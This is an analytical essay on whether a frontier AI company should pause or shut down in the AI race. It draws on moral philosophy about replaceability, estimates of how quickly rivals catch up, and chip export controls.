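In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) focuses more on how people use the race to argue against regulation than on whether the companies could stop racing. He calls their argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that getting ahead even a month sooner makes a country safer than any precaution that would slow it down. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China.

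Abiri disputes the claims that deregulation produces a lasting lead, speeds up innovation and makes countries safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and Abiri credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. Abiri also argues that deregulation removes the safeguards against AI-assisted propaganda, biological weapons and, eventually, AI that nobody can control.

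The evidence that the gap is shrinking also poses a problem for Abiri's side. If rivals can match a new capability within months, a lead isn't worth much, but one company's restraint also delays the capability by only a few months. The comparison with cars is flawed for a different reason: a carmaker required to build cleaner engines can still sell cars, whereas the most important rules for AI might forbid a company to train a model at all.

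Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories. Companies do use it. In its 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Google wrote that in the global competition over AI, "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Google treated the competition as a given and the result as up to legislators. But a company can benefit from a claim that is true, and officials who fear China might make the same argument without any lobbying.

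*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives venture capital a larger role. It defines "deep hype" as promises to transform civilisation that lie too far in the future for anyone to check. It argues that these promises keep investment coming, make one future look unavoidable and regulation look obsolete, and leave private companies in charge. The paper also describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, a claim that has aged badly. In 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had taken 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics (as reported by The Bhutanese). People can now check at least some of what the companies promised. But investors can still have an interest in calling a technology unavoidable even when it is real.

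In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf is similarly suspicious of a company that was asking to slow down. Karpf writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because companies pursue profit and regulation changes what is profitable. He believes that Amodei's concern is sincere, but says Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already has. He would rather the government enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

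Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them, while Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its August risk report suggests that outsiders can stay independent for a while. Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei's plan relied partly on governments and he later proposed legislation. But Anthropic was still suggesting rules it could easily meet.

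### What people who want a stop have asked for

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". This principle naturally supports the argument that a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. A developer could answer that the world is safer with it than without it, but Saunders's principle would require overwhelming evidence of that, and pointing to worse competitors wouldn't be enough.

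However, few of the best-known critics have asked one company to stop alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a binding global shutdown. According to The Decoder, he thinks OpenAI's management is worse than most and some of Anthropic's employees are better, but that the law should treat all the companies the same way. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI also asked governments and companies to install an "off-switch" so they could shut down AI development later if they decided to. Someone could support both demands while believing that one company's exit would change very little.

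Protesters have made different demands of AI companies. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and called on the company to stop immediately. He gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that the company hadn't publicly responded. That same month, other protesters asked Hassabis to commit publicly to stopping if every other AI developer also stopped. According to Stop The AI Race, Hassabis later said he was open to the idea, but that international coordination was a key obstacle.

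Stop The AI Race made the same request of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, when dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). The group wrote that slowing down "requires coordination, not unilateral action", and wanted independent auditors to check that everyone complied. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, argues that a chief executive who "expects" to pause hasn't committed to anything. He is trying to raise each company's *p* in the first table. After Amodei and Altman called for government help in September, he announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to impose a pause within the city. This would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic but not developers elsewhere.

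Coxon didn't ask Anthropic to stop alone either, though his resignation looked like a call for that. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to consider whether to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to "call for different conditions". He told TIME that at minimum he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. According to Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, he also thought that pacing agreements between American companies had become more feasible, and that the companies could consider a temporary moratorium on more capable models. Forlini's (2026) complaint that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do is a little harsh, though Coxon didn't explain how to get the companies to agree.

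What Coxon said about Anthropic was also milder than the headlines. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected competition to make it cut corners later. He thought the staff's worries about OpenAI and China were sometimes "excessive paranoia" that helped justify pushing ahead. He had been there only four months. He still had equity in OpenAI, but he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

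The loss of one researcher probably didn't slow Anthropic down, but the publicity had some effect. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what he said. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted AI regulation, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Mrinank Sharma, a member of Anthropic's safety team, had resigned with a similar warning earlier in the year.

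A large group of employees would have much more power than a single employee, because so few people can do the work. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July calling for ways to slow automated AI research. But the statement, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, said that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories wanted their employers to be able to slow down, but didn't threaten to leave.

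### The argument for one company shutting down

In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that any one of the developers should close on its own and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. He is mainly interested in the signal this would send to governments. They can easily ignore a company that warns of extinction while selling its product, but he thinks they would find it much harder to ignore one that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He admits that this probably wouldn't lead to good regulation or a joint slowdown, but he thinks that racing ahead with some safety research on the side is even less likely to work.

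In Grace's game, fear of catastrophe alone wouldn't justify the shutdown unless the risk were above 90%. Dickens has two further reasons. The shutdown might change what the other players do, and the company could spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out, which might make its rivals' models safer.

In one of Grace's more detailed models, a company does best to put all its effort into safety, even though its rival puts everything into speed and AI that isn't aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom. This choice reduces the company's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. But half of its safety work also benefits the rival, which gets the rival halfway to full safety, and that is worth more than an unsafe victory. The result depends heavily on how much of the safety work the rival would use, and Grace chose one-half for illustration.

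A shutdown could also fail to send the intended signal, or could backfire. One commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* predicts that many people would say the company was making excuses because it knew it couldn't win. Another thinks only OpenAI or Anthropic is well known enough for a shutdown to impress the public. A third expects a fierce backlash from executives, researchers and politicians. He says OpenAI's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023 damaged the tech industry's view of AI safety for about a year, and that a shutdown would be a far bigger event.

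Carl Shulman, replying to Sharpe, objected that a pause by the leader alone narrows its lead and leaves less time for safety work when AI becomes most dangerous. He was writing about countries, but the same could happen among companies. A commenter called Larks answered that the follower might use its new lead to slow down, might pause because it had less reason to hurry, or might no longer have a leader to copy. Shulman saw some truth in the last possibility, but still expected the gap to close.

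A company could also take a step short of shutting down. Several people who replied to Dickens suggested that it stop training new models and keep selling its existing ones, which would cost less and keep its safety researchers employed. In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that a leading company that wants a slowdown should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research (Willison, 2026, quotes him). He said the frontier then wouldn't advance, but this would last only until a competitor caught up. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and was pointing out what he saw as an inconsistency in Anthropic's position.

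Dickens also asks companies that say they would shut down in some circumstances, but not now, how anyone would know when those circumstances had arrived. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, but the company evidently doesn't consider that reason enough to stop.

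## Whether one company's withdrawal changes what gets built

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George is in poor health and has small children, and his wife has to work to support the family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would otherwise go to another young chemist who would pursue the research with more zeal.

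AI developers make nearly the same argument as the older chemist, that someone would replace them and that the replacement would be worse. We'll first ask whether this is a good excuse even when it's true, then look at how true it is.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Williams used George to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for people's happiness. Utilitarians would think it obvious that George should take the job. Williams thought they left out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do. If George has to take the job because of the other chemist's zeal, the other chemist's aims determine how George spends his life.

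In a second example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. Williams says that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. In the same way, if a careful company leaves the field and a careless rival then causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe is still the rival's doing.

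This is a reasonable view about blame, but it doesn't much help someone who mainly wants to prevent the catastrophe. George is also a much better model for an employee than for a new developer. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if George fills it the zealous chemist can't, whereas OpenAI carried on when Anthropic's founders started their company.

Jonathan Glover defended consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (published in Polish in *Etyka*; Glover, 2003). He admitted that this view makes it hard to answer the argument that "someone else will", though the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to take the work.

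Glover didn't think it helped to give the usual reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A full description of the weapons scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job, and if every qualified scientist accepted such a job, nothing would change. We could leave the replacement out of the description, but then following the test can be disastrous. A country might have to disarm because it would be good if all countries did, even though the others won't and will destroy it.

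Glover had more hope for the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can look for more useful research, which their replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle also has a small effect on what colleagues think of weapons work, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job while disapproving of it, perhaps planning to work as slowly as possible, may have to deceive people for years and may find it hard not to do the same in the rest of their life.

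Glover conceded that these effects wouldn't always be enough, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by accepting. But he thought a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal.

A leading AI company is in Russell's position, because its staff could do a lot of other useful work and its withdrawal would be widely known. Glover's point about deception also applies, in a milder form. A company that enters a race reluctantly has to please investors and win customers for years, and in doing so it may stop being reluctant.

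Glover also distinguished between making no difference and making a very small one. He imagined 100 bandits who each steal lunch from one of 100 villagers. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every villager's plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but since each plate holds 100 beans, the villagers again go without lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if twelve companies each bring dangerous AI forward by a month, none of them can excuse itself by saying that a month is too short to matter.

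But the bandits' thefts add up, whereas the replaceability claim is about acts that add nothing to the harm others would do anyway. Derek Parfit discussed such acts in 1984. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

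On Parfit's view, companies that release equally dangerous models at the same time all act wrongly, even though the danger would remain if only one of them held back.

A careful company could find a better defence in another of Parfit's cases. X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a second person's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it, since the poisoned man is no worse off and someone else survives. A company might say that it is like Y because others have already made the danger unavoidable and its own work does some good. The comparison holds only if the danger is already unavoidable, as the poisoned man's death is. Each developer would like to be in Y's position, but the danger from AI still depends on what they all do next, including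 how much pressure they put on each other.

Parfit added that people who do the best they can individually may not have done all they should. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade it to if they can. So even if a company is right that its own exit would achieve nothing, it should still try to get its rivals to stop or slow down with it.

A company that keeps racing while its rivals hold back may also be treating them unfairly. Glover described eight people who offer to push a car up a hill when six would be enough. He accepted that someone who stands aside is being unfair, because the others have to push harder, but denied that this applies to someone who doesn't vote when their party will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover, replies that people who care about fairness think unfairness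 is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. A company that races is more like the person who stands aside from the car, because it can take customers from companies that don't race.

### A company that doubts its own promises

Companies sometimes treat their own future behaviour as fixed too. A company might decline to promise a pause because it expects it wouldn't keep the promise.

Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith described the first version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019), the professor receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off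 and the book would get no review, which is the worst outcome.

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 argument that we should evaluate options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them". This view, called actualism, implies that Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists say he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review, and nothing prevents him from writing it. They object that actualism lets him use his own bad habits as an excuse.

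A company might do best to promise a pause and keep the promise, and worst to promise one and break it after governments have relied on it. If the company's leaders expect to break the promise, an actualist would tell them not to make it. A similar argument for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is that it is better to be honest about what the company won't do. Amodei's own defence was that Anthropic needed flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reprints his October reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company.

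Jackson and Pargetter thought Procrastinate ought to say no, but also that he ought to say yes and then write the review. He can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write the review if he said yes. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do. So a company that makes no promise because it would break one may be choosing the better of two bad options, but it is still failing to do what it should.

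It also matters why the company would break its promise. If pausing would hand the lead to a reckless developer and make everyone less safe, the company could include an exception for that in the promise. If it would break the promise to avoid angering its investors, the company is much more like Procrastinate.

A company can also change how likely it is to keep its word. Suppose keeping a promise is worth 10, making no promise is worth 4 and breaking one is worth nothing. If the company has a 30% chance of keeping the promise, promising is worth 3 on average, so the company shouldn't promise. If it gives an outside body the power to halt its training runs, and this raises the chance to 50%, promising is worth 5 on average, so it should. A company that doubts its own resolve should explain why it can't bind itself more firmly.

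### Counting the months

For someone who cares about outcomes, the net effect of a company is the risk of catastrophe with the company minus the risk without it. A negative number means the company makes the world safer.

Suppose a company's careful practices, including their effect on its rivals, reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. Its presence also makes powerful AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for safety research and new laws. Suppose each month lost adds 0.2 points to the risk. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If the company brings powerful AI forward by *d* months, it changes the risk by 0.2*d* − 1 percentage points.

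| Months by which the company brings AI forward | Net effect on risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.2 |
| 12 | +1.4 |

The company reduces the risk by 0.2 points at four months and raises it by the same amount at six months, though its practices are equally good in both cases.

Someone who says only that "someone else will build it" is using the first row. They assume that the company's withdrawal would cause no delay, so the company gets full credit for its care and no blame for speeding up development. In January Amodei said that others would build AI "nearly as fast", which allows for some delay. In his September essay he wrote, more starkly, that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That statement leaves out how much later those powers would get AI, and the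 other American developers who would still be ahead of them.

The delay isn't necessarily the same as the company's lead. Suppose the leading company would reach some dangerous level of capability in 21 months, and its nearest rival would reach it in 24. If the leader closes and the rival continues at the same speed, the world gets there three months later. But the rival's speed may change:

- If the rival relaxes and works at 90% of its old speed, it takes 26.7 months, so the delay is 5.7 months. With the risk figures above, the leader was making the world slightly more dangerous, by 0.1 points.
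- If the rival hires the leader's researchers, takes over its data centres and speeds up by 10%, it needs only 21.8 months. The delay is then 0.8 months, and the leader was making the world safer by 0.8 points.

A fairly small change in the rival's speed is therefore enough to change the answer. This is a problem for both sides, because it's hard to predict even whether the rival would speed up or slow down. It might slow down because it has one less competitor to fear, or speed up because it could be the first to reach a much larger prize.

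The answer also depends on whether we ask if the company should have entered the field or if it should leave now. Leaving wouldn't undo the acceleration the company has already caused. But some of its good influence would also last, because rivals could keep using its published safety methods. If 0.4 of the 1 point would last without the company, leaving now would give up only 0.6 points. Leaving would then reduce the risk if it delayed AI by more than three months, instead of five.

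The average delay may depend mostly on an unlikely outcome. Suppose there's an 80% chance that a company's exit delays AI by three months, and a 20% chance that it alarms governments into a general slowdown of two years. The average delay is then 7.2 months, and the company should leave even if none of its good influence would survive. Dickens hopes a shutdown would have this kind of effect on governments. If the chance of alarming them is only 5%, the average is about four months and the company should stay. No leading AI company has ever shut down for safety reasons, so I don't see how anyone could be confident about which estimate is closer to the truth.

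### How quickly rivals have replaced withheld work

Companies have held back particular models, and this gives some idea of the delay.

Anthropic held back the first Claude for fear of starting a race. It had about 50 staff when it finished training the model in the summer of 2022. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* that the model was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, two to five months after Anthropic could have released Claude. Anthropic launched Claude the following March, according to NDTV. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had arguably had the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had real commercial consequences.

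Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude postponed the race by a few months at most. OpenAI had been working on its own models all along, rather than building ChatGPT to fill a gap that Anthropic left, and Anthropic kept training too. The two companies had reached a similar point at a similar time, which is evidence that AI developers are replaceable. It doesn't show how fast OpenAI would have gone if Anthropic had closed or never existed. Some people who follow the companies also suspect that OpenAI employees had heard how good Claude was. If so, the unreleased model may even have encouraged OpenAI to release its own.

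Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, that it had been reluctant to release, and Microsoft used OpenAI's technology. Ten weeks is therefore roughly how long a large company under competitive pressure takes to turn an existing model into a product, and developing a new frontier model could take much longer. The episode is better evidence of how much a company's presence speeds up its rivals than of how quickly they could replace it. If ChatGPT's release made Google hurry, a company's presence can bring AI forward by more than the company's own lead.

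Claude Mythos is a more recent case, in which the company holding back was clearly at the frontier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held the model back for four months. Anthropic had trained a model of this class by February 2026. It gave a few partners access so they could strengthen their defences against hacking, announced the model in April, and opened a model of the same class to the public in June, once it had better safeguards. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on Amodei's statement, adds that Anthropic probably lost a considerable part of a lead of several months by waiting.

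If four months was only part of the lead, the nearest rival was more than four months behind. But Amodei was defending his company when he said this, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. OpenAI said on September 1 that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking, about seven months after Anthropic had trained Mythos. That doesn't establish the size of the lead either, because an earlier OpenAI model might have matched Mythos without reaching that level, and the companies use different tests.

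Even with an exact date, we wouldn't know what would have happened if Anthropic had withdrawn completely. Anthropic kept the model and could use it internally. By announcing it in April, Anthropic also let rivals know that such a model was possible and roughly what it could do. If Anthropic had left the field in January, rivals would have had to find this out for themselves.

According to 凤凰网, Amodei said the four-month wait with Mythos gave many businesses time to prepare for AI that is good at hacking. If so, a delay of a few months can be valuable even if rivals will catch up. But the partners could use the time well partly because Anthropic had built the model and let them test their systems with it. A company that had withdrawn from the frontier couldn't have given them that help.

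Amodei's November essay gives the most direct estimate of how far apart the companies are. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full passage, which adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

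These figures suggest that if one American company left, another would reach its present level within a few months. If all of them left, Chinese developers would need perhaps six months to a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would take roughly as long, because the best of them are now Chinese. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have copies, so a company that leaves can keep an existing capability out of the world at most until an open-weight model matches it.

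But all these gaps were measured while followers could still learn from the leaders. Without a leader, they would have to make more of the discoveries themselves, so a rival that is three months behind today might need longer than three months to make the next advance. The gap is probably a good estimate of how soon a rival would replace what the company has already built, but a less accurate one for what the company was about to build.

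With a three-month delay, the calculation above implies that a company reduces the risk by 0.4 points by staying, or makes no difference if some of its influence would outlast it. So we can't tell from the evidence on lags whether a leading company should withdraw. That evidence does rule out a delay of many years from one company's exit, unless the exit changes what governments or rivals do. I also think it makes a delay of exactly zero very unlikely for a company that is clearly ahead.

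### Leaders, followers and employees

If the leading company withdraws, the frontier moves back to wherever the next company is, and governments would notice its exit more than any other company's. But the leader also has the most influence to lose, if Amodei is right that the race to the top works best from the front. Anthropic went further after the White House accord in September, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". That would imply that every other developer's safety work is worthless, and Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better.

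A leading company can slow down without closing, so it can't justify its current speed just by arguing against shutting down. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models, and Constantin reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Steps like these slow a company somewhat but let it keep its staff, its revenue and most of its influence. In the calculation, they reduce *d* without giving up much of the 1 point.

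The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants something between a short delay and a permanent exit. Its response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China then seemed determined to race regardless, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause is less risky for a company than a shutdown, because if it persuades nobody, the company still has its researchers and can start again. That might also make a pause less persuasive.

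A company behind the leader can more credibly claim that leaving wouldn't delay anything, since the leader would still develop the technology first. But it is harder for that company to argue that it needs to stay, because it has less influence over the rest of the industry and the leader's models will pose their risks whether or not it builds its own.

A follower's exit can still matter by giving the leader more room. Suppose the second company is three months behind the leader and the third is nine months behind. If the second company leaves, the leader can delay for up to nine months, instead of three, before anyone overtakes it. The value of the extra time depends on how the leader uses it. A leader that wants to slow down but is afraid of being overtaken might spend all nine months on safety work, whereas one that is already going as fast as it can will just have a bigger lead. A follower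 that thinks the leader is reckless has a reason to stay, but only if its presence makes the leader more careful.

An individual employee is in much the same position as George. The company will probably fill the vacancy, so leaving matters only to the extent that the employee differs from the replacement. Suppose a team has 200 equally important researchers, and one who leaves is 5% more productive than the replacement. The team then works 0.025% more slowly, which delays it by about four hours over two years. A safety researcher's departure does similarly little damage to safety if the company finds someone nearly as good and as committed.

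These numbers would be larger for a few exceptional people, and in the months before the company hires a replacement. But most employees who leave affect the pace of AI far more through how others respond than through the work they stop doing.

Researchers who expect a frontier developer to replace them if they leave should also consider what they could do elsewhere. Parfit imagined 100 trapped miners whom any four people could save by standing on a platform. Three are on their way, and someone else will be the fourth if you don't go. Meanwhile, you could save ten other people by yourself. You should obviously save the ten, because the miners will survive without you. George's best excuse for taking the job was that he had a family to support and nowhere else to work, and few frontier researchers can say that.

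Individual choices can also add up. Amodei asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, and he expects the repetition to have an effect. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he says in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026).

Suppose that five such refusals are enough to make a company adopt a safety practice, and four are not. The fifth refusal tips the decision, but candidates don't know how many others have already refused. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the five has a one-in-five chance of being the fifth, so the expected benefit of refusing is a fifth of the total. Parfit reasoned similarly about voting. A single vote in an American presidential election might have a one in 100 million chance of deciding it, but voting can still be worth the trouble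 when the result affects 200 million people.

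## How far chips and know-how can be controlled

If a leading developer closed, how quickly others replaced it would depend on how many chips they could get and how much they knew about its methods. Only a few companies make AI chips, a few others buy most of them, and governments already restrict who may have them. The growth of computing power therefore depends partly on what these companies and governments decide, though developers often describe it as a trend that everyone else has to adapt to.

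### Who makes the chips

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on a disc of silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Factories, mostly TSMC's in Taiwan, use these machines to make chips that other companies have designed. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data fast enough that the chip doesn't sit idle. Data-centre operators then connect, power and cool thousands of chips.

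| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All of them |
| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70% of contract chipmaking |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | About 62%, 17% and 21% |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with Google, Amazon and AMD some way behind (all United States) | Nvidia has well over half |

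The TSMC figure comes from the market research firm TrendForce, and the memory figures come from Counterpoint Research. All are for the second quarter of 2025. TSMC's share is even higher for the most advanced chips.

A government with power over any one of these stages can delay the rest. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. US export law covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even though neither ASML nor TSMC is American. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, gets around some of these controls by making AI chips for Huawei on older machines, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

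The same few governments could also limit how many chips American developers get. None of them has proposed this, and Taiwan and South Korea would lose a lot of money if they did it. So a start-up cannot control the growth of computing power, but the governments of the countries where these suppliers are based could.

### The growth that companies order

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI's progress to an army cutting down a forest while the trees, which represent legislators, take all day to say hello to each other. He wrote that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws continue for another year or two.

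But a scaling law only describes what happens to a model when a developer trains it with more computation. Someone still has to buy the chips, and much of the buying is by the companies that make the forecasts:

- In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. By November of that year, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.
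- In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. It expected more than a gigawatt of computing capacity from the deal in 2026, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.
- In early 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on equipment and buildings that year, roughly double what it spent in 2025.

Companies can also change these plans. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. This figure and the earlier one cover different periods, so the cut may be smaller than it looks, but OpenAI evidently had some choice about how much to buy.

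A developer could reply that cancelling its order wouldn't reduce the world's supply of chips, which is mostly right in the short run. If factories can make ten million AI chips this year and one company gives up its two million, other developers will probably buy them. The reply is much less convincing over several years, because suppliers decide how many factories to build partly based on how much their customers commit to buy. A developer that signs a long contract today is helping to pay for the growth in chip production in the late 2020s.

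Amodei objects to people who treat AI's risks as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because developers' choices affect how large the risks are. Those choices also affect the amount of computing power.

### What developers say about rivals' chips

Amodei has no doubt that governments can control China's supply of chips. In his January essay he called blocking chips and chipmaking tools perhaps the single most important thing democracies could do. In June he credited export controls with much of the American lead. He wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.

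Nvidia would like to sell to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export controls on chips a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips faster. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI supported export controls that would also promote American technology in friendly countries. But that August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his instinct was that controls on chips don't work, because China could build its own factories or find another way around them.

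Each company's view suits its business, though this is less obvious for OpenAI. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales and leave Anthropic with fewer competitors. These interests aren't a reason to think either company is wrong.

Amodei can consistently ask for export controls while expecting the race to continue without them, because a government can stop a company's rivals from buying chips and the company can't. But anyone who thinks a few governments can limit computing power in China should also accept that those governments could limit it at home. Amodei would say they shouldn't, because democracies need to stay ahead.

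### The rule of November 19, 2026

US policy on chips changed direction twice within a year. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, it would instead consider sales case by case if the seller met conditions such as showing that the United States had enough supply. In May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

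A Chinese developer could still rent Nvidia chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing them. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to stop companies from using such arrangements to avoid the existing restrictions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than the million chips in Anthropic's deal with Google.

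Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule counts those centres together. The rule also applies if an operator later changes who uses the chips. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

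The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but one source said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

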